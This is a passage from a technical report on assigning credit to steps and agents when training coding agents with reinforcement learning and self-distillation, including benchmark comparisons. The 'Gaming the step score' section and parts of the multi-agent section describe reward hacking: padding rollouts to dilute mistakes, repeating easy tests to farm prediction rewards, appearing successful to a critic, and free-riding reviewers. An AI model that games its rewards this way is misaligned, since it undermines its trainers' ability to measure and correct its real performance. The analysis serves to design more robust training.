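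*FLARE* diagnoses every step. To make training data, a large model reads a failed rollout together with the maintainer's patch and the failing tests, then works backwards to the earliest step that explains the failure. It labels each step as safe, trivial or critical and gives a reason. For successful rollouts, the system inserts an error at an important step, continues from there several times, and labels the error critical if the agent seldom recovers. This branching supplies some of the labels and is done only once, before training.

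A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, learns to make these diagnoses from the task and the steps so far. FLARE removes references to the patch and later events from the explanations used to train the model. In an audit of 608 diagnoses, human experts and GPT-5 found the wrong severity in 6.1% and leaked test or future information in 1.2%. They checked whether each diagnosis was sound given the visible evidence, which is easier than checking whether changing the step would have changed the outcome.

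FLARE turns the diagnosis into a step reward using the pass rates of continuations from steps with the same severity or error type. It then adjusts the reward for the step's position, how common the action is in that rollout, and whether the same error recurs. The position weight is

$$\frac{1 + \log t}{1 + \log T}$$

for step $t$ of $T$. At turn 3 of 64 this is 0.41, so an early mistake costs less than half as much as the same mistake at the end. That seems the wrong way round for a task like the clock-change bug, where the early mistake causes everything that follows.

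In reinforcement learning, FLARE averages the step rewards over the rollout, adds the test result, and gives every token the same advantage. It compares this with using the test result alone, from the same starting model and with the same training budget:

| Benchmark | Tests only | Tests and diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 57.4% | 60.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 27.6% | 31.6% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 42.0% | 44.7% |
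| SWE-Compass | 24.1% | 28.5% |

The average gain is about 3.5 percentage points. FLARE tests the parts of its reward only by using them to choose fine-tuning examples for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Training on the examples with the best scores gave an average result of 34.4%, compared with 28.9% for randomly chosen examples. The average fell to 31.5% without severity and to 33.0% without the position weight. The position weight may therefore help identify good examples, even though it is a questionable way to assign blame.

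SWE-TRACE and FLARE both support using richer rewards for whole rollouts. Neither changes how the update divides the reward among steps, so they can't show that finer credit assignment helps coding agents.

### Using test runs as checkpoints

Code has an advantage over most environments because agents often run tests along the way, and each run gives a definite result at a known point. *ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses these results to give some steps their own credit.

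Before every action, the agent writes a short summary of the situation and predicts the result. For a test, it predicts pass or fail and whether the command will exit cleanly. It also chooses to trust the prediction or abstain. A correct trusted prediction earns $\alpha$, an incorrect one costs $\gamma$, and abstaining has a small fixed cost. Ge and colleagues set

$$\gamma = \alpha\,\frac{q^*}{1-q^*}$$

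so that trusting a prediction pays only if it is right with a probability above $q^*$. If $q^*$ is 75%, a wrong prediction costs three times what a right one earns.

Repositories rarely match exactly, so ANTE groups steps across rollouts by their prediction. One group contains the steps that predicted a pass and another the steps that predicted a failure. For each step, the method adds up the prediction rewards from that point to the end, giving $W$. It compares $W$ with the average in the group, $\hat V$, and with the average among steps that also made the same choice to trust or abstain, $\hat Q$. Before rescaling, the step term is

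$$W - \tfrac{1}{2}(\hat V + \hat Q)$$

ANTE adds this to the whole-run advantage. Steps that don't run a check get only the whole-run advantage.

Ge and colleagues trained 7B, 14B and 32B models on repository tasks and a 9B model on terminal tasks. All the models had already been fine-tuned on the same successful rollouts.

| Reinforcement learning | 7B, Verified | 14B, Verified | 32B, Verified | 9B, Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
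|---|---|---|---|---|
| No predictions | 24.4% | 41.8% | 51.0% | 18.0% |
| Predictions, whole-run credit | 25.4% | 43.6% | 54.2% | 22.5% |
| Predictions with rewards and step credit | 27.2% | 46.2% | 57.2% | 24.7% |

The last two rows show that rewarding predictions and adding step credit together raised scores by 1.8 to 3.0 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.2 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The ablation removes both at once, so we can't tell how much step credit contributed. The 7B gain is also about one standard error, and repeated evaluations of a single trained model don't capture variation between training runs. Still, scores rose in every setting, which makes ANTE the strongest evidence here for step-level credit on repositories.

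ANTE's step term rewards good predictions, which is different from the credit defined at the start. The final test result enters only through the whole-run advantage. In the clock-change rollout, the agent would correctly predict that its own misguided test passes, and the step would earn $\alpha$ even though the diagnosis is wrong. The method relies on agents usually making better edits when they can foresee the effects. At 32B, the share of correct predictions rose from 44% to 69% during training, and the success rate rose too.

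### Gaming the step score

A step reward gives an agent something new to exploit. Zhang notes that the usual practice of valuing a state by the sum of later step scores lets a model collect points for safe, unnecessary steps. Twenty routine steps at 0.9 each total 18, while a correct five-step repair at the same score per step totals 4.5.

Averaging removes the direct reward for length, but an agent could still dilute a serious mistake by adding harmless commands. In FLARE, such a mistake counts for half as much if the rollout is twice as long, and the labelling instructions forbid marking a step as unsafe merely because it is redundant. The agent would have to vary the added commands enough to avoid the discount for common actions. FLARE doesn't report this behaviour, but training would favour it if it appeared.

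One approach is to make the final tests outweigh everything else, as SWE-TRACE does with its margin. A failing attempt then can't earn more than a passing one, however good its style. This doesn't help when all eight attempts fail, because the rubric score alone then determines their ranking.

PURE, a 2025 method for reasoning models, replaces the sum of later step scores with the lowest one. A rollout whose lowest step score is 0.1 then has a value of 0.1 however many good steps it contains, so padding doesn't raise it. Coding agents often do well to try something, see it fail and revert it, but PURE would count the failed experiment against every step before it, even if the repair succeeded. If the judge wrongly gave one step a low score, that would also count against every earlier step.

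Crediting each step with the change in predicted value is more forgiving. An agent that makes a bad edit and then reverts it loses value and regains it, for a total of zero, so it gains nothing by repeating the cycle. This holds only if the actual reward replaces the prediction at the end. Otherwise, the agent can gain reward by looking successful to the critic, which is a risk whenever it is trained on a prediction before the outcome is known.

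Comparing rollouts can also expose undeserved credit. In *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a search agent summarises its work and cites the earlier turns that mattered. Cited turns in successful rollouts get more weight. The agent could exploit this by citing every turn, so the system looks for similar turns in the other rollouts. If both successful and failed rollouts cite similar turns, those turns get no extra weight. If at least two successful rollouts and no failed ones cite them, their weight rises further. Turns that only failed rollouts cite can get a heavier penalty.

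Self-Credit beat the strongest competing methods on the BrowseComp-Plus search benchmark by 8.5 percentage points with an 8B model and 5.6 with a 32B model. The test set has only 83 questions, so the gains are about seven and five questions. The check also requires a way to tell whether two actions match. Yin and colleagues match searches by the documents they return, but there is no equally simple test for whether two edits to a repository do the same thing.

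ANTE relies on execution, which makes its predictions hard to fake, but an agent can still choose what to predict. It could run an easy test ten times, predict each result correctly, and earn ten rewards. Because $W$ sums all later rewards, the steps before those tests would look better too. Ge and colleagues limit the size of the step term, which reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it. A trainer could reduce it further by rewarding a prediction only when the code has changed since the last run of the same test.

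## Learning from written feedback

Most of the methods described so far reduce feedback to numbers, which discards details such as the error message in the clock-change task, which shows that noon on the day of the change converts to a time one hour off. Putting such a message in a language model's prompt changes the probabilities the model gives to the next token, and self-distillation turns that change into a training signal. In ordinary distillation, a small student model learns to match the predictions of a larger teacher. In self-distillation, the teacher and the student are the same model, but the teacher has extra text in its prompt.

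### Re-scoring an attempt with the feedback in view

In January 2026, Hübotter and colleagues introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which has four steps:

1. The model writes an attempt $y$ at a question $x$.
2. The environment returns feedback $f$, such as an error message.
3. The same model reads the question and the feedback, then computes the probabilities it would now give to the tokens of the original attempt. It doesn't write a new one.
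4. Training moves the model's predictions without the feedback towards its predictions with the feedback.

The third step takes little time, because scoring existing text is much faster than generating it.

The distance between the two sets of predictions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the possible next tokens $v$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

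It is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. SDPO adds up the divergence between student and teacher over every position in the attempt:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\bigr)$$

The update treats the teacher's probabilities as constants. Otherwise the model could lower the loss by learning to ignore the feedback. Reducing this loss has the same effect as a policy gradient in which each possible token $v$ at position $t$ has its own advantage:

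$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Tokens that the feedback makes more likely get a positive advantage, and tokens that it makes less likely get a negative one.

Suppose a model has to rewrite the time-conversion helper in a single answer. It writes `offset` and then `monday`, so the code looks up Monday's offset instead of the offset for the given date. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose only two tokens are possible at each position.

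| Position | Token | Without the error message | With it | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `offset` (written) | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| 1 | `convert` | 0.05 | 0.10 | +0.69 |
| 2 | `monday` (written) | 0.80 | 0.10 | −2.08 |
| 2 | `date` | 0.20 | 0.90 | +1.50 |

The divergence is 0.02 at the first position and 1.36 at the second, so nearly all of the correction applies to the incorrect word, `monday`. GRPO would give both written tokens the same penalty. With a full vocabulary, it would also spread the probability taken from `monday` over all the alternatives, while SDPO directs it to `date`. SDPO can make this correction even if all eight attempts fail and every GRPO advantage is zero.

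The real model behaves much like this in a small demonstration. Hübotter and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, then gave it the feedback "Don't include n." When the model re-scored its answer with this feedback, the probabilities of most tokens barely changed, but those of the few tokens that caused the error fell, even though the feedback contained no corrected code.

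If another attempt in the group passed, the standard prompt gives the teacher that attempt instead of an error message. Having the teacher's weights follow the student's with a delay made training more stable, as did basing the loss on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that measures how far each distribution is from their average.

On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming-contest problems, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and it reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. Larger models gained more, as expected if the teacher's quality depends on how well the model uses feedback in its prompt. On science questions and tool-use tasks where successful attempts were the only feedback, SDPO averaged 70.2% against GRPO's 66.6%, but it had a lower final score than GRPO on biology with both models tested.

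For a LiveCodeBench problem, the model writes one program, and the feedback message is about that program. In a 64-turn rollout, the trainer has to decide what text to give the teacher at each turn. That choice matters a great deal because a token's advantage in SDPO depends only on how probable the token is under the teacher at that point. Later tokens don't enter the formula, so any information about distant consequences has to come from the text the teacher is given.

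### A hint at the faulty turn

Cursor applied the idea to single turns in Composer 2.5, which it released in May 2026. When the model could have written a message better, Cursor writes a short hint and inserts it into the context at that point. The model with the hint is the teacher, and the model without it is the student. A KL loss moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's for that turn only. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the final reward continues over the whole rollout.

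When the model calls a nonexistent tool, the hint is a reminder that lists the available tools. With this list in its context, the model assigns less probability to the wrong name and more to a valid one. A hint can correct the mistake the first time it appears, while training on a shared final reward would need thousands of rollouts to detect it. Cursor also used hints to change the model's coding and communication style.

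Cursor published no ablation, so it's unclear how much of Composer 2.5's improvement came from the hints. The announcement also leaves out how Cursor chooses which turns get hints. The choice is easy for a failed tool call, since the environment reports the error immediately. But the edit at turn 3 of the clock-change rollout produced no error, so to write a hint for it, a person or a model has to know how the run ended and work out why.

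### How much the teacher should see

A trainer could avoid that diagnosis by showing the teacher a run that succeeded. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on customer-service and shopping tasks in *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight*. The customer-service tasks come from the τ-bench benchmark, in which a simulated customer wants to return or exchange an order, and the final state of a database determines whether the agent succeeded. At every turn, the teacher saw a complete successful run by another model and re-scored the student's action.

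Agents trained this way performed worse than before training. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score fell from 27.2% to 22.5% on the retail tasks and from 21.8% to 17.4% on WebShop. A 30-billion-parameter model also scored lower on both.

Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to the teacher's access to later actions. For example, a successful clock-change run might open the helper at turn 3 and edit it at turn 6, while the student has read only the report module by turn 6. The teacher favours editing the helper because it has the successful run in its prompt. Training then encourages the student to edit a file it has never opened.

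Their own method, HINT, shows the teacher a written diagnosis instead of the full run. After each rollout, a "reflector" (by default the agent's own model) reads the whole run, including the outcome, and writes a short diagnosis of each turn. The teacher re-scores a turn using that turn's diagnosis, the tool output and the final outcome, but doesn't see any later actions.

HINT raised the smaller model to 34.9% on the retail tasks, compared with 33.2% for GRPO. The difference is only about two of the 115 test tasks, but HINT used one rollout per task instead of eight and about half as much GPU time. Its lead was clearer on WebShop, at 68.8% against 65.0%.

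The diagnoses shifted the teacher's corrections from the symptoms of an error to its cause. In one run, the agent invented a customer's name and looked it up, and the tool replied only that it couldn't find the user. Given this reply, the teacher diverged from the agent mainly on the invented name. When the teacher was given the diagnosis instead, it diverged on the choice to use the lookup tool, since the agent should have asked the customer. Over all turns where the agent chose the wrong tool, the diagnoses raised the share of the divergence on the tool's name from 2.2% to 37.6%.

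One of the researchers checked 75 of the reflector's diagnoses and found 58.6% correct, 9.3% partly correct, and the rest wrong or empty. The reflector repeatedly attributed failures to the latest turn instead of the earlier one where the run went wrong, much as *TrajAudit*'s tool did. These runs average about ten turns, and finding the right turn is probably harder in a run of 64.

*What and When to Distill* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) varied what the teacher sees in household and shopping tasks, from the environment's immediate response to a full successful run. Feedback closely tied to the action worked better than longer or more revealing text.

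The maintainer's patch is the most revealing text for software repair. *SWE-Ladder* (2026) divides this evidence among three stages of a repair. While the agent searches for the fault, the teacher sees which files and lines the maintainer changed. While the agent reproduces the bug, the teacher sees the tests that the repair should make pass. The teacher sees the patch itself only while the agent edits. Simple rules assign each turn to a stage based on its tool call.

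Training goes through the stages in that order, with 30 updates for searching and 20 each for reproducing and editing. GRPO continues on the complete rollouts throughout. The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved with two sets of agent tools.

| Training | R2E-Gym tools | OpenHands tools |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 13.0% |
| GRPO | 10.4% | 11.2% |
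| GRPO, teacher sees the full patch | 12.4% | 12.4% |
| GRPO, evidence in stages | 16.4% | 17.6% |

With the R2E-Gym tools, giving the teacher the full patch helped the agent solve more tasks but made it less likely to check its fix. The share of runs in which it reran its own reproduction of the bug after the last edit fell from 22.6% to 16.2%. A teacher that already has the fix assigns little probability to searching or checking. Giving the teacher staged evidence instead raised the share of runs with this check to 30.0%.

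The order of the stages seems to matter. Training them in reverse gave 11.4%, and training all three at once gave 12.4%. Matching the teacher's evidence to the stage had a smaller effect. In a shorter, 30-update experiment on the search stage alone, the agent reached 14.4% when the teacher saw the changed locations and 13.6% when it saw the full patch, a difference of four tasks. That experiment produced 4.8 points of the full method's 6.8-point gain, so most of the benefit may come from teaching the agent where to look, the step that failed in the clock-change rollout.

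These results come from one model and one training run per method. The four-point lead over the full-patch teacher is a little under two standard errors, before counting variation between training runs. The GRPO baseline also performed poorly with the R2E-Gym tools, averaging 83 steps per attempt and finishing only 36% of attempts before hitting a limit. A better-tuned baseline might narrow the gap.

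### The same diagnosis used in three ways

A trainer can use a diagnosis in several ways, and Liu and colleagues compared three of them using the same kind of reflections. In the first, the agent imitates the corrected action that the reflector suggests. In the second, the trainer combines the teacher's disagreement into one reward per turn. In the third, used in HINT, the diagnosis guides each token through the teacher's probabilities. The results below are for the 4-billion-parameter model, which wasn't trained on the airline tasks.

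| Use of the diagnoses | Retail | Airline | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.2% | 12.0% | 21.8% |
| Imitate the corrected action | 29.1% | 15.0% | 46.7% |
| One reward per turn | 31.4% | 17.5% | 60.1% |
| Guidance for each token | 34.9% | 19.6% | 68.8% |
| GRPO, without diagnoses | 33.2% | 17.8% | 65.0% |

The methods rank in the same order on all three benchmarks. Imitation suffers most from the reflector's errors because it trains the model to reproduce every wrong correction. A single reward per turn can show that the turn was bad but not which part to change. Both methods did worse than GRPO, which used no diagnoses, so a detailed diagnosis can help less than a simple success-or-failure signal if it is used badly.

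The first two variants had only one training run each, and the 3.5-point gap between the last two variants on the retail tasks is about four tasks. The 8.7-point gap on WebShop, which has 691 test tasks, is stronger evidence that the form of the feedback matters. The imitation variant uses only the suggested action, not the explanation, so the content isn't exactly the same in all three variants.

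Imitation works better when the agent trains only on attempts that pass tests. *Hindsight Hint Distillation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses hints to produce new attempts at software tasks. A second model reads a condensed record of a failed run and the maintainer's patch, then writes a hint of about one sentence. The agent starts the task again with the hint in its prompt. If the new attempt passes the tests, it joins the training data. A wrong hint usually leads to another failed attempt, which the trainer discards.

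A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model started at 43.0% on SWE-bench Verified. Three rounds of training it to imitate its successes without hints raised its score to 44.0%, while also including its successes with hints raised it to 51.2%. The model that wrote the hints was weaker than the agent on this benchmark, so the agent probably wasn't just learning from a stronger model. A second agent reached 42.0% with hints and 38.0% without.

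Placing the hint in the middle of a run gave the Qwen model only 47.2%. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because a late hint can't prevent early mistakes, and because the agent learns to change course in response to an interruption that won't come when it works alone. HINT avoids the second problem because its diagnoses never appear in the student's context.

Li and colleagues take a more cautious approach in a method called SERL, which lets the final reward decide whether an action becomes more or less likely and uses the feedback mainly to adjust the size of the change. If $\Delta$ is the teacher's log-probability for a token minus the student's, the token's weight is

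$$w = \mathrm{clip}\bigl(e^{\,\mathrm{sgn}(A)\,\Delta},\ w_{\min},\ w_{\max}\bigr)$$

where $\mathrm{sgn}(A)$ is +1 for a rollout with a positive advantage and −1 for a negative one. In the two-token example, a failed attempt would give `monday` a weight of 8 and `offset` a weight of about 1.06, before clipping brings the larger one down. The penalty then falls more heavily on the word that caused the failure. A misleading hint could make the penalty too large or too small, but it couldn't turn the penalty into a reward.

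SERL applies these weights only to the tokens of the action, not to the reasoning before it, and reduces their influence as training goes on. With the environment's immediate response as feedback, it succeeded on 90.0% of ALFWorld tasks and 80.1% of WebShop tasks, 14.7 and 16.0 points above GRPO.

The feedback weights only scale the advantage, so they can't help when every attempt fails and the advantage is zero. SERL also includes a direct distillation loss on the action tokens, which still works in that case. But that loss can push an action in a direction the final reward doesn't support, so feedback in SERL isn't strictly limited to scaling the reward-based update.

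### Reminders for coding agents

*OPRD* (Luo, Lai and colleagues, October 2026) is the most direct test of these ideas on large repositories. It gives the teacher two kinds of reminder after a failed rollout. A global reminder turns the final test results into advice that the teacher sees at every turn. A turn-local reminder refers to one tool output, and the teacher sees it only while scoring the next turn.

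In the clock-change rollout, the global reminder might be that times on the day of the change are an hour off. A turn-local reminder, attached to the output of turn 2, might be to check where the report module gets its times before editing it. The teacher would see both reminders at turn 3 but only the global one at turn 4. Showing the local reminder for only one turn prevents advice about one decision from distorting the scores of later ones. The system also discards reminders that would reveal the reference patch.

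After a failed rollout, OPRD trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities through a KL loss. After a success there are no reminders, and training makes every token the agent wrote more likely. With the two losses weighted equally, OPRD averaged 47.9% across SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual, compared with 46.0% when it used the KL loss for all rollouts.

The direction of the KL loss also mattered somewhat. SDPO and OPRD both put the student first in the formula, which weights each token by the student's probability, so the loss concentrates on the student's confident mistakes. Putting the teacher first lowered the average to 46.7%.

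Before this stage, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the model twice, first on 8,000 successful coding runs and then on 2,000 examples of following reminders. The table gives the average score after each stage, measured without reminders in the agent's prompt.

| Stage | 4B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 36.6% | 44.4% |
| Imitating coding runs | 39.3% | 47.9% |
| Learning to follow reminders | 41.6% | 50.5% |
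| OPRD | 47.9% | 55.9% |

The two supervised stages account for 5.0 of the 11.3 points the smaller model gained, and OPRD accounts for the other 6.3. For the larger model, the supervised stages account for 6.1 of the 11.5 points gained.

The second supervised stage adds 2.3 points itself and also makes OPRD more effective. Without it, OPRD brought the smaller model only to 44.3%. The model acted on 49.3% of reminders before this stage and on 77.1% after it. This matters because the teacher's probabilities can't correct the student if the teacher would make the same mistake with the reminder in view.

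Training the model on reminders worked slightly better than showing them during the test. When the fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model received both kinds of reminder, its average score rose by 4.9 points, to about 46.5%. After OPRD, it scored 47.9% without reminders. The trained model also made about half as many errors while working, such as ignoring a tool's response or failing to check an edit. On 200 validation tasks, Luo and colleagues counted 446 errors by the starting model and 222 after OPRD.

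OPRD's main results don't include a comparison with GRPO, so they don't show that written reminders work better than a pass-or-fail reward. Luo and colleagues also didn't report a version that learned only from successes. Learning from successes uses no written feedback, and some of the 6.3 points must come from it.

### GPU kernels and uninformative feedback

Written feedback doesn't always help. Barnes (2026), in *Surprisal-Guided Selection*, tried SDPO on GPU kernels, small programs that run operations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics processor. The goal is a kernel that gives correct results and runs faster than a reference version. Barnes adapted a 120-billion-parameter model to five test tasks, once with a teacher that saw the results of running the code and once with one that saw only the prompt.

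There was no sign that the execution feedback helped. With it, 26.3% of kernels were correct and faster than the reference, compared with 30.4% without it. Results varied by about eight points across the three training seeds in both cases, so the average difference could easily be noise, but the version with feedback did worse in all three pairs of runs.

Barnes hypothesizes that feedback becomes redundant when the environment already measures speed on a continuous scale. This explanation fits poorly with how SDPO works. SDPO replaces the reward with the teacher's probabilities, so neither version trained directly on the measured speed.

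A simpler explanation is that the messages contained little to learn from. The model had already learned to write correct kernels about 98% of the time, so most messages would have reported a speed rather than an error. A message like "Runs at 0.9 times the reference speed" doesn't indicate which line to change.

The version without feedback may also have involved almost no learning. A teacher with the same prompt and nearly the same weights as the student gives nearly the same probabilities, so the student has little to learn from it. In the one seed for which Barnes reports the starting score on these tasks, the model went from 37.5% to 38.8%. If the version without feedback did learn almost nothing, the experiment mostly compares no training with a small amount of training on uninformative messages. The experiment is evidence that SDPO has limits on tasks like these, but it doesn't contradict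 the gains on tasks where the feedback identifies a mistake.

### Replies from users

A user's reply is also written feedback, from the person who wanted the work done, but it may arrive after dozens of turns. *The Verification Horizon* describes a collection of 125,528 conversations between a coding assistant and senior engineers at one company, recorded during their daily work.

The engineers wrote things like "no, revert it", rephrased a request, or moved on to the next task. They didn't give scores, so the Qwen team had a language model read each reply and label the preceding work positive, neutral or negative. The model had to quote the words that supported its label and choose neutral if in doubt. It separately recorded whether the engineer's judgement was fair.

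Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of the labels were neutral, 20.0% negative and only 3.5% positive. Satisfied engineers rarely praise the assistant. Complaints were also much clearer, as 81.8% of the negative labels were high-confidence, compared with only 18.7% of the neutral ones. More than half of the complaints were about faulty execution, and about a fifth were about a misunderstood request.

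Training the agent to imitate the full conversations gave an average score of 41.8% on three SWE-bench benchmarks. Leaving out the work that users rejected lowered the average to 37.2%. Giving that work a weight of 0.8 raised the average to 44.4%, but a weight of 0.5 lowered it to 35.1%. It's odd that a half weight did more harm than removal, so some of these differences may be noise.

The team's explanation is that rejected work still contains useful material. If a user rejects the clock-change patch, for example, all 64 turns get a negative label, including the competent ones.

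Changing the weights only affects how strongly the agent imitates something. To push it away from rejected work, the team used a method called Span-KTO. It builds on Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single examples labelled good or bad and doesn't need pairs of answers to the same request. Each example is a span, here the agent's complete response to one user request. For a span $S$, the method first measures how much more likely the response has become than it was under the model before training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

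$$r(S) = \sum_{t \in S} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

It compares this with $z$, a running average over recent spans. The loss is

$$\ell(S) = \begin{cases} -\lambda_w\, \sigma\bigl(\beta\,(r(S) - z)\bigr) & \text{if the label is positive} \\ -\lambda_l\, \sigma\bigl(-\beta\,(r(S) - z)\bigr) & \text{if the label is negative} \end{cases}$$

where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, $\beta$ controls how sharply the loss responds, and $\lambda_w$ and $\lambda_l$ set the weights of praise and complaints. Minimising the loss makes praised responses more likely and rejected ones less likely.

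The push is strongest when $r(S)$ is close to the average and weakens as $r(S)$ moves away from it. At $\beta(r(S)-z) = -4$, a rejected response gets only about 7% of the maximum push. This limits how much useful behaviour the agent unlearns along with the mistake. Span-KTO uses ordinary imitation for responses that receive a neutral reply, so in practice it treats such a reply as mild approval.

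On SWE-bench Verified, Span-KTO scored 59.8%, compared with 54.2% for imitating all the conversations and about 55% for the best reweighting. On the company's internal benchmark, it scored 28.1%, compared with 14.8% for plain imitation. An automated judge found that when the Span-KTO agent failed to solve a task, it wasted less effort and explained its problems more clearly. These figures use each method's best checkpoint, and the benchmarks don't measure whether the engineers were happier with the agent.

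Span-KTO uses a reply only to label the preceding work as good or bad. "No, revert it" and "the totals are still an hour off when the clocks change" would count equally against the whole response in training. In self-distillation, the second reply would also be a useful hint for the teacher, which could then direct the correction at the code that handles the clock change.

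## Dividing credit among several agents

So far, this report has discussed rollouts in which a single agent does all the work. Many coding systems split the work among several agents. A coder may exchange drafts with a reviewer, or write a program while another agent writes tests for it. A lead agent may divide a large task among subagents that work in parallel. Training these systems requires estimating how much each agent contributed, as well as which of its turns mattered.

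The simplest rule gives every agent the team's reward. Suppose a coder and a reviewer attempt the clock-change bug eight times and pass twice. In one passing attempt, the reviewer sees that the report module was correct and directs the coder to the helper. In the other, the coder finds the helper unaided, and the reviewer approves the patch without reading it. Both reviews get +0.75. In one of the failed attempts, the reviewer points to the helper but the coder ignores the advice, and that good review gets −0.25. A subagent that competently carries out a mistaken plan is penalized in the same way.

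The shared reward still moves each agent's policy in the right direction on average. The coder is part of the reviewer's environment, so the usual policy gradient applies. But the gradient is noisier because each agent's reward also varies with the other agents' choices, and the environment keeps changing as its teammates learn.

The signal for a supporting role can also fade. If the coder learns to succeed 95% of the time alone, even a perfect reviewer can add only five percentage points, and a careless reviewer earns almost as much reward as a perfect one. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey by Zhang (2026), who also wrote the credit-assignment survey, lists this free-riding among the common failures of trained teams.

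### The team with and without one member

A more precise rule credits each agent with the difference between the team's result and what it would have been without that agent. Suppose the coder succeeds 40% of the time alone, the reviewer never succeeds alone because it writes no code, and together they succeed 70% of the time. Removing the reviewer lowers the success rate by 30 points, and removing the coder lowers it by 70. These credits add up to 100 points, 30 more than the team's 70, because the 30 points that require both agents are counted twice.

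The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, avoids the double counting. It imagines the agents joining the team one at a time and averages what each adds over every possible order. If the coder joins first it adds 40 points, and if it joins second it adds 70, so its share is 55. The reviewer adds 0 or 30, so its share is 15. For a team $N$ of $n$ agents, where $v(S)$ is the success rate of a subset $S$, agent $i$'s share is

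$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

| | Coder | Reviewer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if the agent is removed | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Shapley value | 55 | 15 | 70 |

A fair division isn't necessarily the best training signal. Suppose the coder starts writing quick drafts that depend on review, so that its success rate alone falls to 20% while the team's rises to 80%. The coder's Shapley value drops from 55 to 50, so training on it would discourage a change that helped the team. The simple difference between the team's results with and without the coder rises from 70 to 80. This difference is also a valid training signal, because the result without an agent doesn't depend on what that agent did and can serve as a baseline.

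Both measures require results from runs that didn't happen. A trainer could save the coder's draft and finish the task with and without the review, much like branching for a single agent's steps. If the two outcomes in each pair were independent, measuring the reviewer's 30 points with a standard error of 10 would take about 45 pairs. Removing each agent in turn from a team of ten requires ten extra team configurations, while an exact Shapley value requires results for all 1,024 subsets.

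Current methods therefore approximate each agent's credit. C3, a March 2026 method, replaces one agent's contribution with a default and usually has a language model estimate what would have followed. Zhang treats this estimate as a proxy for real runs. SHARP samples some possible subteams and combines a Shapley-style term with the team's reward and a reward for tool use. Its reported improvements average 23.7% over single agents and 14.1% over other multi-agent methods.

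Only four of the 56 core methods in Zhang's credit-assignment survey, which covers work up to July 2026, are multi-agent, and SHARP is one of them. M-GRPO compares different team compositions to estimate each agent's contribution, then applies GRPO within each agent's own rollout. MAPPA has an AI evaluator score every action.

Dr. MAS changes only the baseline, normalising each agent's rewards against that agent's own average and spread. If coders average a reward of 0.7 and testers 0.3, subtracting a common average of 0.5 encourages typical coder behaviour and discourages typical tester behaviour, regardless of what either did. Dr. MAS reports a gain of 5.6 points on mathematics tasks. The test tasks the survey names for these four methods are mathematics and data analysis, so the evidence for large coding projects is very limited.

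### A coder and a test writer

Most of the coding evidence comes from pairing a coder with a test writer, because software can check what both produce. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang et al., 2025) describes CURE, in which one model plays both roles. For each contest problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests, and the system runs every program against every test. Each program earns a point for every existing, trusted test it passes, and counts as correct if it passes all of them.

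A generated test that accepts every correct program earns a point for each wrong program it catches. A test that rejects even one correct program loses a point for each wrong program it lets through. If six of the programs are wrong, a valid test that catches five of them earns 5, while a test that accepts everything and a test that rejects everything both earn 0.

Wang and colleagues compared this rule with a simpler one that gives a reward of 1 to any test that accepts all the correct programs, even an empty test. Wrong programs passed valid tests 42.2% of the time with the simpler reward and 36.5% with the full rule.

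Training on 4,500 problems raised the accuracy of tests written by 7B and 14B Qwen models by an average of 37.8 percentage points. Their coding accuracy rose by only 5.3 points when they wrote a single program, and by 9.0 points when they wrote 16 programs and used 16 of their own tests to choose among them. Most of the improvement was therefore in testing, which helps coding mainly when the model can choose among several attempts.

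*Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) mixes shared and separate rewards. The coder and the tester both receive the program's pass rate on trusted tests, plus a reward for their own role. The tester's own reward is the pass rate of a reference solution on its tests. Alone, this would favour easy tests, much like the simpler reward in CURE. The shared reward gives the tester some incentive to write tests that help the coder improve.

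The coder and tester have different prompts, and after the first turn each rollout has its own history, so ordinary GRPO groups would compare responses to different situations. Zhao and colleagues instead sample four candidate messages from the same agent at the same point, compare them, and continue from the best one. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the coder and tester together scored 5.0 points higher on LiveCodeBench than a single agent trained with GRPO.

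When a trained multi-agent system is compared with a single agent, the difference in scores includes whatever the additional agents contribute without any training. *MAS-OPD* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of adding a second agent separately from the effect of training. In its system, a coder and a tester first work independently, then see where their outputs disagree and revise until they agree or run out of turns. The table gives LiveCodeBench scores averaged over five runs.

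| Agents and training | 1.7B models | 4B models |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, untrained | 16.7% | 20.1% |
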